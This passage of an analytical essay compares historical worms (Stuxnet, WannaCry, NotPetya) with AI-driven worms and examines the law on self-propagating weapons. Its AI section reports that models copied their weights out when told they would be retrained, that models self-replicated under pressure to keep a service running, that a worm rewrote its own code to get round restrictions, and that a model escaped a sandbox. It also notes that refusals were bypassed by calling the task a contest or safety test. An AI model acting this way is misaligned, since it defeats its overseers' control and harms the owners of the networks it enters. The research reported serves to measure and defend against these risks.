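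Each copy of Stuxnet carried a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The records included 1,800 different network domains. Because the worm could not spread across the open internet, Symantec concluded that it had got out through other organisations that worked with the first five.

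Stuxnet's makers may not have seen its spread beyond the target as a failure. They had to get code onto a computer with no outside connection, and they started by infecting other people's machines. Symantec suggests that they may have accepted the extra infections in order to reach the target. If so, Stuxnet is poor evidence of whether a state can confine a worm, because its makers may not have tried very hard to confine it.

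Stuxnet's earlier history supports the same conclusion, because its makers loosened the limits on its spread when they wanted a better result. In *Stuxnet 0.5* (Symantec, 2013), McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe an early version that spread only through project files for Siemens software. Its target check was even stricter and compared the labels on the plant's equipment with the layout at Natanz, down to the number of centrifuges in each stage. Later versions could also spread through USB drives and local networks. McDonald and colleagues take the more aggressive spread and the new method of attack as signs that the first version had not fully achieved its purpose. Since the makers changed both at once, outsiders cannot tell whether the narrow spread was the problem.

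Stuxnet is not known to have damaged industrial equipment outside Iran. It still did some harm to the owners of the other infected computers, because it hid on their machines and let its operators run any program there. On computers with the relevant Siemens software, it also replaced the file that engineers' programs used to communicate with controllers. The substitute passed most requests through unchanged, but the engineers could no longer trust what they saw on their screens. Every owner who found the worm also had to pay someone to remove it.

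### WannaCry's accidental brake and NotPetya's missing border

WannaCry, which began spreading on 12 May 2017, did not check whether a computer was an intended target. It encrypted the files on vulnerable Windows computers and demanded a ransom. Europol's early estimate was 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Undark reports that some British hospitals turned away non-critical patients or diverted ambulances. Investigators have blamed the attack on North Korea.

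Before encrypting anything, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it shut down. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the name on the first day to track infections, and discovered that he had stopped most of the spread. The makers may have meant the check as a kill switch, or as a way to avoid analysts, whose test systems often answer requests to any address.

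Registering the domain did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and a computer that could not reach the domain was still at risk. Attackers tried to take the domain offline so that the worm would start spreading again. Other people released versions with the domain check altered or removed. In August 2018, more than a year after Hutchins registered the domain, a variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

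The attackers who released NotPetya on 27 June 2017 targeted Ukraine by hiding the worm in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many businesses there used to file their taxes. This controlled only where the worm started. NotPetya then used stolen passwords and leaked exploits, including EternalBlue, to move through whatever internal network it was on, without checking which country a computer was in. A multinational company with one office in Ukraine could therefore spread it around the world. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug company Merck. American prosecutors have charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, but the worm also reached Rosneft, an oil company controlled by the Russian state.

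It is well established that NotPetya caused billions of dollars in losses, but the exact total is uncertain. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time, put it at $10 billion, an estimate that nobody has audited. The 2020 American indictment gives nearly $1 billion for just three victims. Dubber and Lazar's total of more than $14 billion for WannaCry and NotPetya together presumably rests on estimates similar to Bossert's.

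The attackers may not have cared about foreign victims. Some analysts think they wanted to frighten foreign companies away from Ukraine, in which case the damage abroad was partly deliberate. That motive is a weaker explanation for the damage to Rosneft, a Russian oil company.

### Spread and harm compared

| Worm | Limits built in | Did it spread beyond its target? | Did it do harm there? |
|---|---|---|---|
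| Morris, 1988 | A check for earlier copies, with a one-in-seven exception | It had no specific target, but far too many copies built up on each machine | Yes: overloaded computers and lost staff time, but no lasting damage |
| Welchia, 2003 | Removal date in 2004 | It had no specific target beyond vulnerable computers | Yes: congested networks and unplanned restarts |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 versions | Target check, cap for each USB drive, end date | Yes: about 40,000 of 100,000 counted infections were outside Iran | Some: compromised computers and clean-up, but no confirmed damage to equipment |
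| WannaCry, 2017 | A domain check that may not have been meant as a limit | It had no specific target | Yes: encrypted files and disrupted hospitals |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Release through Ukrainian software | Yes: worldwide, including Russia | Yes: destroyed data and losses in the billions |

Only Stuxnet and NotPetya had a definite target, and both spread beyond it. Stuxnet checked that it had reached its target before doing damage, whereas NotPetya attacked almost any Windows computer it could enter. If NotPetya had included a reliable test for Ukrainian computers, it might still have reached Maersk's offices around the world without destroying their data.

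Stuxnet also avoided the kind of harm that Morris and Welchia caused, because it did not flood networks as it spread. An analyst at the security company ESET, writing in SecurityWeek, called its infections worldwide "tiny" compared with those of Conficker and similar malware. The makers' choice to spread it through USB drives and local networks probably did more to limit infections than the cap of three computers per drive.

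### Does Stuxnet show that careful design works?

Supporters of permitting such weapons can fairly point to Stuxnet's target check. The worm reached tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, in many kinds of workplaces, but there is no confirmed case of it sabotaging the wrong plant. No laboratory test could have matched that scale. This is evidence that a maker can limit physical damage even after losing control of where the code goes.

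It is harder to say how many other weapons could meet the same standard. Symantec speculated, based on the worm's features, that Stuxnet took about six months and five to ten core developers, plus managers and testers. If the estimate is roughly right, many governments and some companies could have done the programming.

Other requirements were harder to meet. The makers needed detailed plans of the plant, which Symantec thinks an insider or earlier malware may have stolen, and matching controllers and other equipment to test the attack on. They also used four flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, and stole digital certificates from two hardware companies so that parts of the worm would look like legitimate software. A state may manage all this if it prepares for years against one plant, but a state that wants to retaliate within a week almost certainly can't, and will have to use a weapon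 with a cruder check or none.

The check was also unusually easy to write because very few places have dozens of those particular converters driving motors at those speeds. It would be harder to write one for an army's payroll office, whose computers may be identical to a hospital's. The attacker could check for a network name or a language setting, but allies and bystanders can share these, and administrators can change them. Stuxnet is therefore better evidence about weapons aimed at rare industrial equipment than about weapons aimed at ordinary office computers.

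Supporters also have to consider how quickly analysts worked out Stuxnet's design. A Belarusian security company reported the worm publicly on 17 June 2010, and by 6 August Symantec had described how it could hide code on industrial controllers. The worm's wide spread gave analysts more samples to study, and Symantec eventually collected 3,280. Analysts had worked just as quickly in 1988, when Spafford knew of at least eleven decompiled versions of the Morris worm within five weeks of its release.

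Stuxnet's makers may have learned from others in the same way. In 2008, criminal malware had exploited one of the Windows flaws they used. A security magazine had described another in April 2009, but Microsoft did not patch it until September 2010. A target check does not prevent this kind of reuse.

### How much five cases can prove

One clear example is enough to show that something can happen, and these five worms provide examples of three things. A small exception can defeat a limit, as it did in the Morris worm. A worm can do harm merely by spreading. A strict target check can prevent physical damage on machines that the worm should never have reached.

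Five cases cannot show how often limits fail, partly because they do not all test the same thing. WannaCry's makers may not have intended any limit, and NotPetya's apparently relied on where they released it to contain its spread. Only the other three worms clearly had limits written into their code. Their makers were a student, an anonymous party and, probably, two governments working together. A military planner could reasonably say that Morris's mistake is weak evidence of what a professional team would do.

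The bigger problem is that all five became famous because they caused trouble or spread widely. A worm that infected one network, completed its task and stopped might never be noticed. Suppose that states have released 100 worms, of which 20 escaped, and that researchers discover nine in ten of the worms that escape but only one in twenty of those that don't. They would then know of 18 worms that escaped and 4 that stayed within their limits. More than 80 per cent of the known worms would have escaped, compared with 20 per cent of all those released.

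The early version of Stuxnet is a real example of this problem. Somebody submitted it to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. It passed its stop date in July 2009, a year before Stuxnet became publicly known, and Symantec did not publish an analysis of this version until 2013. McDonald and colleagues say that more versions exist but that nobody has recovered them. If the later versions had spread as narrowly as this one, the operation might have remained secret.

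Missing cases could also make the record look better than it is. An early version of Stuxnet played recorded readings back to the plant's operators during an attack so that everything would seem normal. If another worm did the same in the wrong factory, the owners might blame faulty valves and never look for malware. Outsiders can't tell how many cases of each kind are missing, although worms that spread widely are probably easier to find.

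A government that has released worms that went unnoticed would know more about them than the public does, but it has little reason to publish its record. Its knowledge may also be incomplete. Stuxnet's operators could receive reports only from infected computers that could reach the operators' servers, and the owner of a weapon that sent no reports would know even less about where it had spread.

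## What AI-driven worms and agents can do so far

Earlier worms could do only what their makers had programmed into them or added in later updates. Scharre wrote in 2018 that malware "is static" because it can spread and hide after release but "cannot modify itself". Mike Walker of DARPA told him "We don't have a path" to software that could write new code to achieve a goal. David Brumley of the Mayhem team was less sure, and thought someone could produce adaptive malware that got out of control and was "a really big pain for a while".

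Researchers have now built worms that use large language models to work out their own attacks. These models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text, including program code, and can write code to carry out an instruction. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory networks where the researchers had planted flaws, so it is a better guide to what the software can do than to how far a worm would spread outside the laboratory.

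### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes a worm that researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge built and released on an isolated network. The worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, that was small enough for a single graphics processor (GPU). The model was not especially good at hacking, so the researchers added ordinary software that gave it tools, a record of what it had already tried, and advice suited to its current step. One component proposed a plan and another checked it against earlier failures. After several failures in a row, the worm had to try a different idea.

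On each target, the worm looked for a weakness, got in, gained administrator control and started a new copy of itself. The copies shared any passwords they found. A copy on a machine without a suitable GPU sent its queries to a machine that had one.

The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and smart devices. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time, without human help. Each run began with one copy that had no information about the network.

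| Stage | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm correctly identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| New copy started running | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper's introduction gives 73.8 per cent as the share of the network exploited, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, which is the share of identified flaws that the worm exploited.

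Only 44 per cent of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, but the worm made up for this by trying again. If every attempt had the same independent chance, two attempts would succeed on 69 per cent of machines and three on 82 per cent. In practice, the failures were concentrated on the difficult machines. In about two-thirds of the failures, the worm chose a suitable attack but made a mistake in the code. The researchers expect better models to make fewer of these mistakes.

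They also tested the worm on flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The worm relied on published information that the researchers had made available to it and did not discover the flaws itself. This is still an important change from Conficker, which could improve only when its makers sent an update. A worm that can turn a public warning into a working attack can use the work of security researchers unconnected to its makers.

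### What the worm could change about itself

The Toronto worm wrote new attack code to suit each machine, so the limit Walker described no longer holds. It did not improve the model it ran on, and nobody had asked it to. It sometimes altered its own code to get round a restriction, although its instructions did not call for this.

The researchers concluded that no safeguard running on an infected machine could reliably contain the worm, because the worm controlled that machine. They put the barriers beyond the worm's reach, in the underlying software that runs the virtual machines. They also stopped treating the worm's own logs as proof of where it had spread, and checked each machine directly.

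A state that releases a weapon into an enemy's network can do neither, because it has no protected layer underneath the enemy's computers and usually cannot inspect them. Limits such as Stuxnet's target check and end date would have to be stored on the same machine as the agent, which may be able to edit them. A bug can make a conventional worm ignore a limit, but the worm will not rewrite a limit because it obstructs a task, as an agent might.

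The experiment also did not test whether the worm could leave some machines alone. The worm's objective was to take over as many machines as possible, and every machine on the network was a legitimate target. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* suggests that a state could "in principle" combine the worm's abilities with a way of choosing targets. Researchers could test this prediction by marking some of the 33 machines as off limits and counting how many of those the worm attacked.

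### Taking the model along

An AI worm has to carry a model with it or find one to use. The main Toronto runs did not test this, because a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for every copy of the worm. This setup let the researchers run several experiments at once. In a separate test, the worm installed and started the model on a machine with its own GPU in 22 of 32 attempts.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether AI agents could break into a server, find a password, copy a model across and get it running (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). Earlier work had mostly tested only the copying. Researchers at Fudan University, for example, reported in 2025 that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but they had given it access to the destination machine.

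The Palisade results show where the difficulty lay. The rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 33% |

All three Claude models could nearly always break in, so the improvement over nine months was in getting a large piece of software to run on an unfamiliar computer. OpenAI's models also got better at producing working copies, with success rates rising from zero for GPT-5 to 33 per cent for GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight Qwen model rather than themselves, because their own weights stay on their makers' servers, while Qwen3.6-27B copied itself.

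The Toronto worm, by contrast, failed in most of its attempts to take over a machine, but it produced a running copy on 88 per cent of the machines it did take over. The Toronto researchers had built special tools for installing copies, and their targets had many kinds of flaw, whereas the Palisade agents used general-purpose tools against servers with one easy flaw each. Combining special tools with a stronger model could presumably improve results at both stages, though neither team tested this.

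Refusals reduced the success rates. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 requests, so it produced a working copy in only about 15 per cent of all runs. Air and colleagues point out that the owner of an open-weight model can remove the safety training behind refusals, and that describing the task as a contest or a safety test sometimes got round them. Refusals would therefore at most briefly delay a state that was building a weapon.

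In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy used a different flaw to break into the next machine and then launched its successor, without human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues describe one complete chain, so the demonstration does not show how often such a chain would succeed. They had prepared the machines and directed each copy to its next target.

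### Finding computers that can run it

The copies need powerful hardware. The largest model in the Palisade tests takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two expensive GPUs, and even the smaller ones ran on a data-centre GPU. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

This matters for the argument from reach because a factory's isolated control network may have no machine that can run a large model. An AI worm would then have to plan before entering that network, carry a much smaller model, or follow fixed rules, as Stuxnet did.

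An Anthropic study published on 12 October 2026 suggests that hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) reports that the researchers ran a model split across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, or roughly $825 in total. In a simplified test, a different model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole cycle of spreading from one machine to another. Small models could do many of the separate steps but still made mistakes when combining them. Anthropic predicts that small models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues.

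The researchers based their estimate of how far such a worm could spread on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, most of them TV boxes. If each copy of the model needed 15 boxes, a network that size could run about 130,000 copies, though each would be slow. The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that the worm would probably need days to copy itself, and that the researchers call their estimates rough. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found the result unsurprising but cautioned that nobody had independently verified it. He thinks people who use AI to improve their hacking are currently a bigger threat than rogue AI systems.

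Criminals can also get around the hardware problem by using somebody else's model. In the summer of 2026, a Symantec decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service captured the full instructions for a criminal agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the agent was designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It was supposed to find targets, steal passwords, install software that generates cryptocurrency for the attackers, and reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned.

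This is good evidence that criminals want to run attacks without supervision, but it does little to show that they can. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so Symantec could see how the agent was designed but not whether it worked. An agent that depends on other people's models is also easier to stop than one that carries its own, since the owner of a hijacked service can shut it down.

### A slower worm

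The Toronto worm spread much more slowly than past worms. In seven days it grew from one machine to about 21, including the first, doubling every 38 hours on average. Code Red doubled about 60 times as fast, and Slammer about 16,000 times as fast. The AI worm is slow because it needs hundreds of responses from its model for each target.

The average is only a rough guide, because the worm did not grow exponentially. It spread at a fairly steady rate at first, reaching half the network in about five days, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. Nobody knows how it would grow on a network with thousands of machines. A real worm that began with a single GPU might also be slower than this one, which could use the shared pool.

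If the average held, the number of infected machines would grow by only about 1 per cent in the 30 minutes an engineer might take to respond to an alert. It would triple if the attack ran unnoticed through a 60-hour weekend. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and in that time the number would grow about 80-fold, more than enough to infect every machine on a network of this size. People who notice a worm like this therefore have time to decide what to do about it.

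The Palisade chain was much faster, at about 54 minutes per machine. Air and colleagues argue that defenders working by hand could not keep up with copies appearing that fast. The copies had an easy flaw to exploit and had the locations of their targets, so they would probably spread more slowly outside the experiment. But faster hardware and more efficient models will make AI worms quicker, and the extra time defenders have today may not last.

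The slow pace of AI worms undermines one of a state's main arguments for autonomous weapons, which is speed. A worm that needs hours to plan an attack will not outpace defensive software that reacts in milliseconds. Its advantage is that it can attack machines its makers knew nothing about.

### Planted flaws and absent defenders

The researchers gave every machine in the Toronto network at least one flaw that the worm could exploit. Real networks mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, and the worm spent as much effort on each protected machine before giving up as it did on each vulnerable one, its average would fall from about three new machines a day to about two a week. The Toronto network was also flat, meaning that every machine could reach every other, whereas many organisations divide their networks into segments.

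The network also had no antivirus software, no active firewalls and no staff watching for intruders. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and it left obvious signs, such as connections on unusual channels and the same stolen passwords appearing on one machine after another. HotHardware's *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* argues that existing tools should still detect such a worm because it relies on flaws that are already public.

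That reply is only partly right, because the worm also exploited weaknesses specific to individual machines, including default passwords and badly configured websites. These often have no published exploit for a detector to recognise, and the worm exploited them about as successfully as it did known software flaws. Detecting the worm by its behaviour is more promising, since an AI worm has to move large files or send a steady stream of queries to a GPU. Developers who wanted to keep it hidden would try to disguise this traffic, and no published experiment shows how well that would work.

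The Toronto researchers acknowledge all these limits but say they do not affect the central finding that a worm can plan its own attacks and run on stolen computers. That is fair, but their further claim that disabling any subset of infected machines would not neutralise the worm is too strong. Copies on machines without GPUs could not plan anything by themselves, and only five machines in the simulated network had GPUs. Defenders who cleaned those five and cut the connection to the outside pool would have left every other copy without a model.

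### Acting without orders

The Toronto and Palisade researchers told their agents to spread. Dubber and Lazar fear a different danger, that an agent could copy itself without being told to.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Air and colleagues report that the institute saw no model attempt to copy itself spontaneously, but other researchers have set up conditions in which models did. In one study, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to the computers needed. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus further on documents saying that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials,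 compared with 0.5 per cent without those documents.

These experiments show that a model can decide to copy itself if the situation gives it a reason. They give little evidence of how often such situations arise, because the researchers designed the experiments to bring out this behaviour.

Agents have already gone beyond the limits of a test without copying themselves. Air and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic described in 2026, in which its model Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also went beyond what anyone had asked of them. For a state, this may be a more pressing problem than self-propagation, because an agent that breaks into the wrong country's network can cause an international crisis even if it never copies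 itself.

### How soon a whole campaign

A worm that spreads for a week through an undefended network is far less capable than a HACCA. The forecast that HACCAs might become feasible by about 2028 to 2030 extrapolates two trends in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Researchers measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and count a system as able to do the task if it succeeds half the time.

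The forecasters set the threshold at one month of expert work, or about 192 hours. On software tasks, the leading system of December 2025 managed about 6.5 hours, and they assumed that this length would double every seven months. It would then reach the threshold after 4.9 doublings, in late 2028. On hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute had measured about 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025, with a doubling time of eight months. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take 7.2 doublings, or until spring 2030.

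The forecasters call this a naive extrapolation, and small changes in the assumptions shift the dates a lot. If a campaign requires six months of work instead of one, the dates become 2030 to 2032. But Air and colleagues cite a more recent METR estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, software skills would pass the one-month threshold in the second half of 2027, and so would hacking skills if they improved equally fast.

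The threshold may also be the wrong one, because a long campaign needs abilities that these tests hardly measure, such as staying hidden for months while defenders search. A HACCA would become possible only when all of these abilities were good enough. It would also need to be reliable, and the system that could do 6.5-hour tasks half the time could succeed four times out of five only on 55-minute tasks. Failing in more than half of its attempts didn't stop the Toronto worm, because nobody was watching and it could try again, but an alert defender might discover a weapon the first time it failed.

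## What existing law requires of self-propagating weapons

No arms treaty deals specifically with worms, but general rules on warfare and on relations between states already make some worms unlawful. Under these rules, what a weapon does to people and property, and what its owner could have known before releasing it, matter more than whether it copies itself.

Suppose a state at war wants to disable its enemy's air-defence computers. It could release a selective worm, which spreads through civilian machines across the region but runs its payload only on the air-defence system. Or it could release a blanket worm, which disables every machine it enters.

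### What counts as an attack

Most of the rules that protect civilians in war apply only to attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. The Tallinn Manual counts a cyber operation as an attack if a reasonable person would expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

The blanket worm will leave many computers intact but useless, and the manual reports that its experts disagreed about whether this counts as damage. Some thought a loss of function was never damage. Most thought it was if the owner had to replace a physical part, but they disagreed about a computer that works again after its operating system is reinstalled. A few would count any loss of use as damage.

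Governments also disagree about what counts as an attack. France includes any operation that stops equipment from providing its service, even temporarily, and the ICRC also counts disabling a computer. Israel requires physical damage. On the Israeli view, a worm that shut down every office computer in a city would not be an attack if nobody was hurt and nothing broke as a result. The wider view seems better suited to worms, because a hospital scanner that stops working is useless to patients even if the hardware is intact.

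Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is intangible and therefore not an object, so deleting it is not in itself damage. On that view, a worm that erased a country's pension records but left the computers running might not count as an attack. A minority wanted to protect data that civilians depend on.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, points out that armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians and their property in military operations generally. A worm that clogs civilian networks, as Slammer did, could breach this duty in wartime even if nobody regards the congestion as an attack.

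### Distinction

The rule of distinction requires armed forces to direct their attacks only at military objectives. Additional Protocol I also forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Unpredictable spread does not in itself break either rule, because a worm can reach systems its makers did not foresee and still damage only its intended targets.

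The Tallinn Manual treats malware as unlawful by nature if it will inevitably spread into civilian networks and do harm there that its user cannot control. Uncontrolled spread alone does not break this rule. The manual's commentary gives the example of malware like Stuxnet, which spreads widely but damages only particular enemy equipment.

The selective worm therefore passes if its target check works. The blanket worm almost certainly fails if the state releases it on the internet, where it will disable machines that hospitals and water companies rely on. But the same code might be lawful inside a military network with no connection to civilian computers, because every machine it could reach would be a military objective. The state would need good evidence that the network is isolated, since a contractor's laptop can carry a worm out.

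Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, argues that autonomous weapons cannot be unlawful as a class, because armed forces already use some of them lawfully. Her examples include missiles that select their own targets and sea mines that determine when to fire a torpedo. These are good evidence that a weapon may lawfully choose a target without a person's approval, but much weaker evidence about worms, because missiles and mines do not multiply after they are deployed.

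### Proportionality

Even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected at the time, which is hard to apply to a worm whose path nobody can foresee.

Suppose planners estimate a one in ten chance that the blanket worm escapes from the military network, and think it would then disable 50,000 civilian computers. The average is 5,000, but the likely outcomes are none and 50,000. The treaty gives no formula for weighing such a risk. A commander has to consider how bad the escape would be and what those computers do. If he has no basis for any estimate, it is hard to see how he could conclude that the expected harm is not excessive.

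The selective worm must also meet this test. In the rocket-motor example, the payload ran on the right machine but still cut off the heating to a housing estate. Such an effect counts if a reasonable planner would have expected it to injure civilians or damage their property.

Jensen argues that software could in principle weigh civilian harm against military advantage. He cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the "reasonable military commander" standard need not be tied to human commanders. Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests that the law's terms may be vague on purpose, so that experienced people can interpret them and defend their decisions later. A learning system needs precisely labelled examples, which Venkatasubramanian thinks are almost impossible to create for such terms.

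Jensen argues that a weapon unable to apply the rule is unlawful, but that nothing in the law establishes that a machine could never apply it. This reading is fair but gives little help to a state that wants to release an agent now. People can weigh the harm before release if the agent's target check is fixed, but an agent that chooses new targets as it goes would have to weigh the harm itself each time.

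### Precautions, and whether a person must be there

Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians. When targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must pick the one that endangers civilians least. If a remotely operated tool would disable the air-defence system just as well with less risk to civilians, the state should use that tool instead of a worm. An expiry date and a cap on spread are easy to add, so a state would struggle to justify leaving them out.

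Jensen denies that these rules require human judgement at the moment of attack. The duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which he takes to include commanders at every level as well as the person who fires. In an example he borrows from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, a fighter pilot cannot see the target clearly in bad weather and relies on the briefing and the aircraft's computers. The pilot does no legal analysis, because others did it beforehand. Armed forces treat such attacks as normal.

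The ICRC disagrees. It says the rules require people to make judgements specific to the circumstances, and that any AI used in attacks, including in cyberweapons, must be designed to let them do so. Greece and Germany also support some degree of human control over selecting and attacking targets, but the United States does not regard human control as an end in itself. Jensen is right that states have not agreed on a general requirement.

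However, his example supports some worms better than others. People had examined that particular target before the pilot took off. The makers of a Stuxnet-like worm can do something similar if they know the plant, but nobody has examined a target that an AI agent discovers on its own three weeks after release.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is harder to satisfy. It applies if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Jensen accepts that nobody can call back a shell, but says every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using information it receives from outside or gathers on its own.

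Suppose the enemy hands its air-defence computers over to civilian air traffic control while the selective worm is still spreading. The computers still match the worm's stored description, so the worm will attack them. If the attack began when the state released the worm, the duty to cancel it may already have ended, as it does for a shell in flight. If the attack begins only when the payload runs, the duty lasts until then.

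The second reading seems better, because a shell lands within minutes and a worm may wait for months. It also fits the Tallinn Manual's view that constant care requires awareness of the situation throughout a cyber operation. A state that adopts this reading should not release a destructive worm behind an air gap unless the worm can receive information about such changes or detect them itself. But this is an interpretation of the treaty, and a state that wanted to use such a worm could defend the first reading.

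### Reviewing a weapon that may change

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

Reviewers cannot test a worm on every computer it might reach, but they can test whether the selective worm leaves alone machines that almost match its target and whether it stops spreading when it should. They might approve the blanket worm only for isolated military networks.

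They would also have to decide when an altered weapon needs another review. Makers often replace an exploit and keep the payload. The worm will then damage the same kinds of machine, but it may spread to very different ones. A new exploit can therefore change whether the weapon is lawful.

According to Jensen, a weapon that adapts or learns in use may need follow-up reviews. Such reviews may be impossible for an AI worm, because no lawyer can examine a copy that has rewritten part of its code inside an enemy's network. The reviewers would have to decide before release which changes the worm could make, but the Toronto worm sometimes altered its own code without instructions. Jensen also concedes that states do not always strictly observe the duty to review.

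### Sovereignty and intervention in peacetime

Most state hacking happens outside armed conflict, where none of these rules on attacks applies. In that setting, a state breaks international law if an act is legally attributable to it and breaches a duty it owes to another state. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) considers the two duties that cyber operations are most likely to breach. Schmitt directed the Tallinn Manual project and relies on the manual for several of his conclusions.

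The first duty is to respect other states' sovereignty. Schmitt thinks an operation clearly breaches it by causing more than trivial physical damage or injury on another state's territory. The prevailing view seems to be that permanently disabling computers is also enough, whether the government or a private company owns them. He mentions the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and required hard drives to be replaced. States have not agreed on a threshold for temporary failures.

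In peacetime, the blanket worm would probably violate the sovereignty of every country where it permanently disabled machines. The selective worm would violate the sovereignty of the country whose air-defence system it wrecked, but perhaps not of the countries it only passed through. France is stricter and treats any cyberattack by another state on French digital systems as a violation. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty applies to cyber operations. Schmitt found no other state that had publicly agreed, though the Pentagon's chief lawyer had shown some sympathy for this view.

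The second duty is not to intervene in matters that international law leaves to each state, such as its elections or foreign policy. An act breaches this duty only if it is coercive, meaning that it takes away the other state's choice rather than just influencing it. A worm that altered vote counts would be coercive, but one that spread false stories about a candidate might not be. Unlike a breach of sovereignty, intervention also requires intent.

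The requirement of intent matters for worms that spread beyond their targets. Schmitt imagines a state that uses autonomous software to steal vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories discover the theft and shut down to check their data, which delays the vaccine. The state did not intend the delay, so in Schmitt's view it did not unlawfully intervene. A country harmed by accident will therefore often have to rely on the sovereignty rule, which Britain says does not exist.

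### Whether a state answers for copies it cannot control

Losing control of a worm does not relieve a state of responsibility for it. Schmitt explains that an operation by a military unit legally counts as an act of its state, even if the unit could not have anticipated the consequences. Autonomous systems are not independent actors in law, because people program them and decide to use them.

A state might still say it made an honest and reasonable mistake about where the worm would go. The law on such mistakes is unsettled. Schmitt thinks they do not excuse a violation of sovereignty, because the victim would then bear the loss with no right to reparations. He argues that the less control a state has over an operation, the more reasonable it is for it to carry the risk. This seems right for worms, since the victim had no choice and the state could have chosen a weapon it was able to stop.

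The state's responsibility probably changes if someone else takes over a copy. In the rocket-motor example, a criminal found the agent and removed its limits. If he released it again, that would be a new operation, and a state is generally not responsible for private people who act without its instructions, direction or control. It would still be responsible for what its own release did. Victims first have to prove which state made the worm, and they may then find it hard to prove which release infected them.

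Automatic hacking back must meet additional conditions. A state may sometimes respond to another state's unlawful act with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. The response must be proportionate and aim to stop the wrong or obtain reparations, not to punish. The victim state must normally call on the other state to stop first, although several governments reject that requirement when a warning would make the response ineffective.

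Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that is responsible for the original act, and most of the Tallinn experts thought that a victim acts at its own risk if it misidentifies that state. Software might have little evidence of who is responsible. Hugging Face, for example, did not know for days who had attacked it. A state facing a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest can instead plead necessity, which does not depend on knowing the attacker. But the response must be the only way to protect that interest, and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Software that responds automatically would have to assess all of this before it responded.

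### When a commander is guilty

A state may owe reparations even if none of its officers has committed a crime. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent or knowledge, and recklessness is not enough. A commander who releases an unpredictable agent during a war without intending it to hit civilians or knowing that it will is therefore unlikely to be directly guilty of a war crime.

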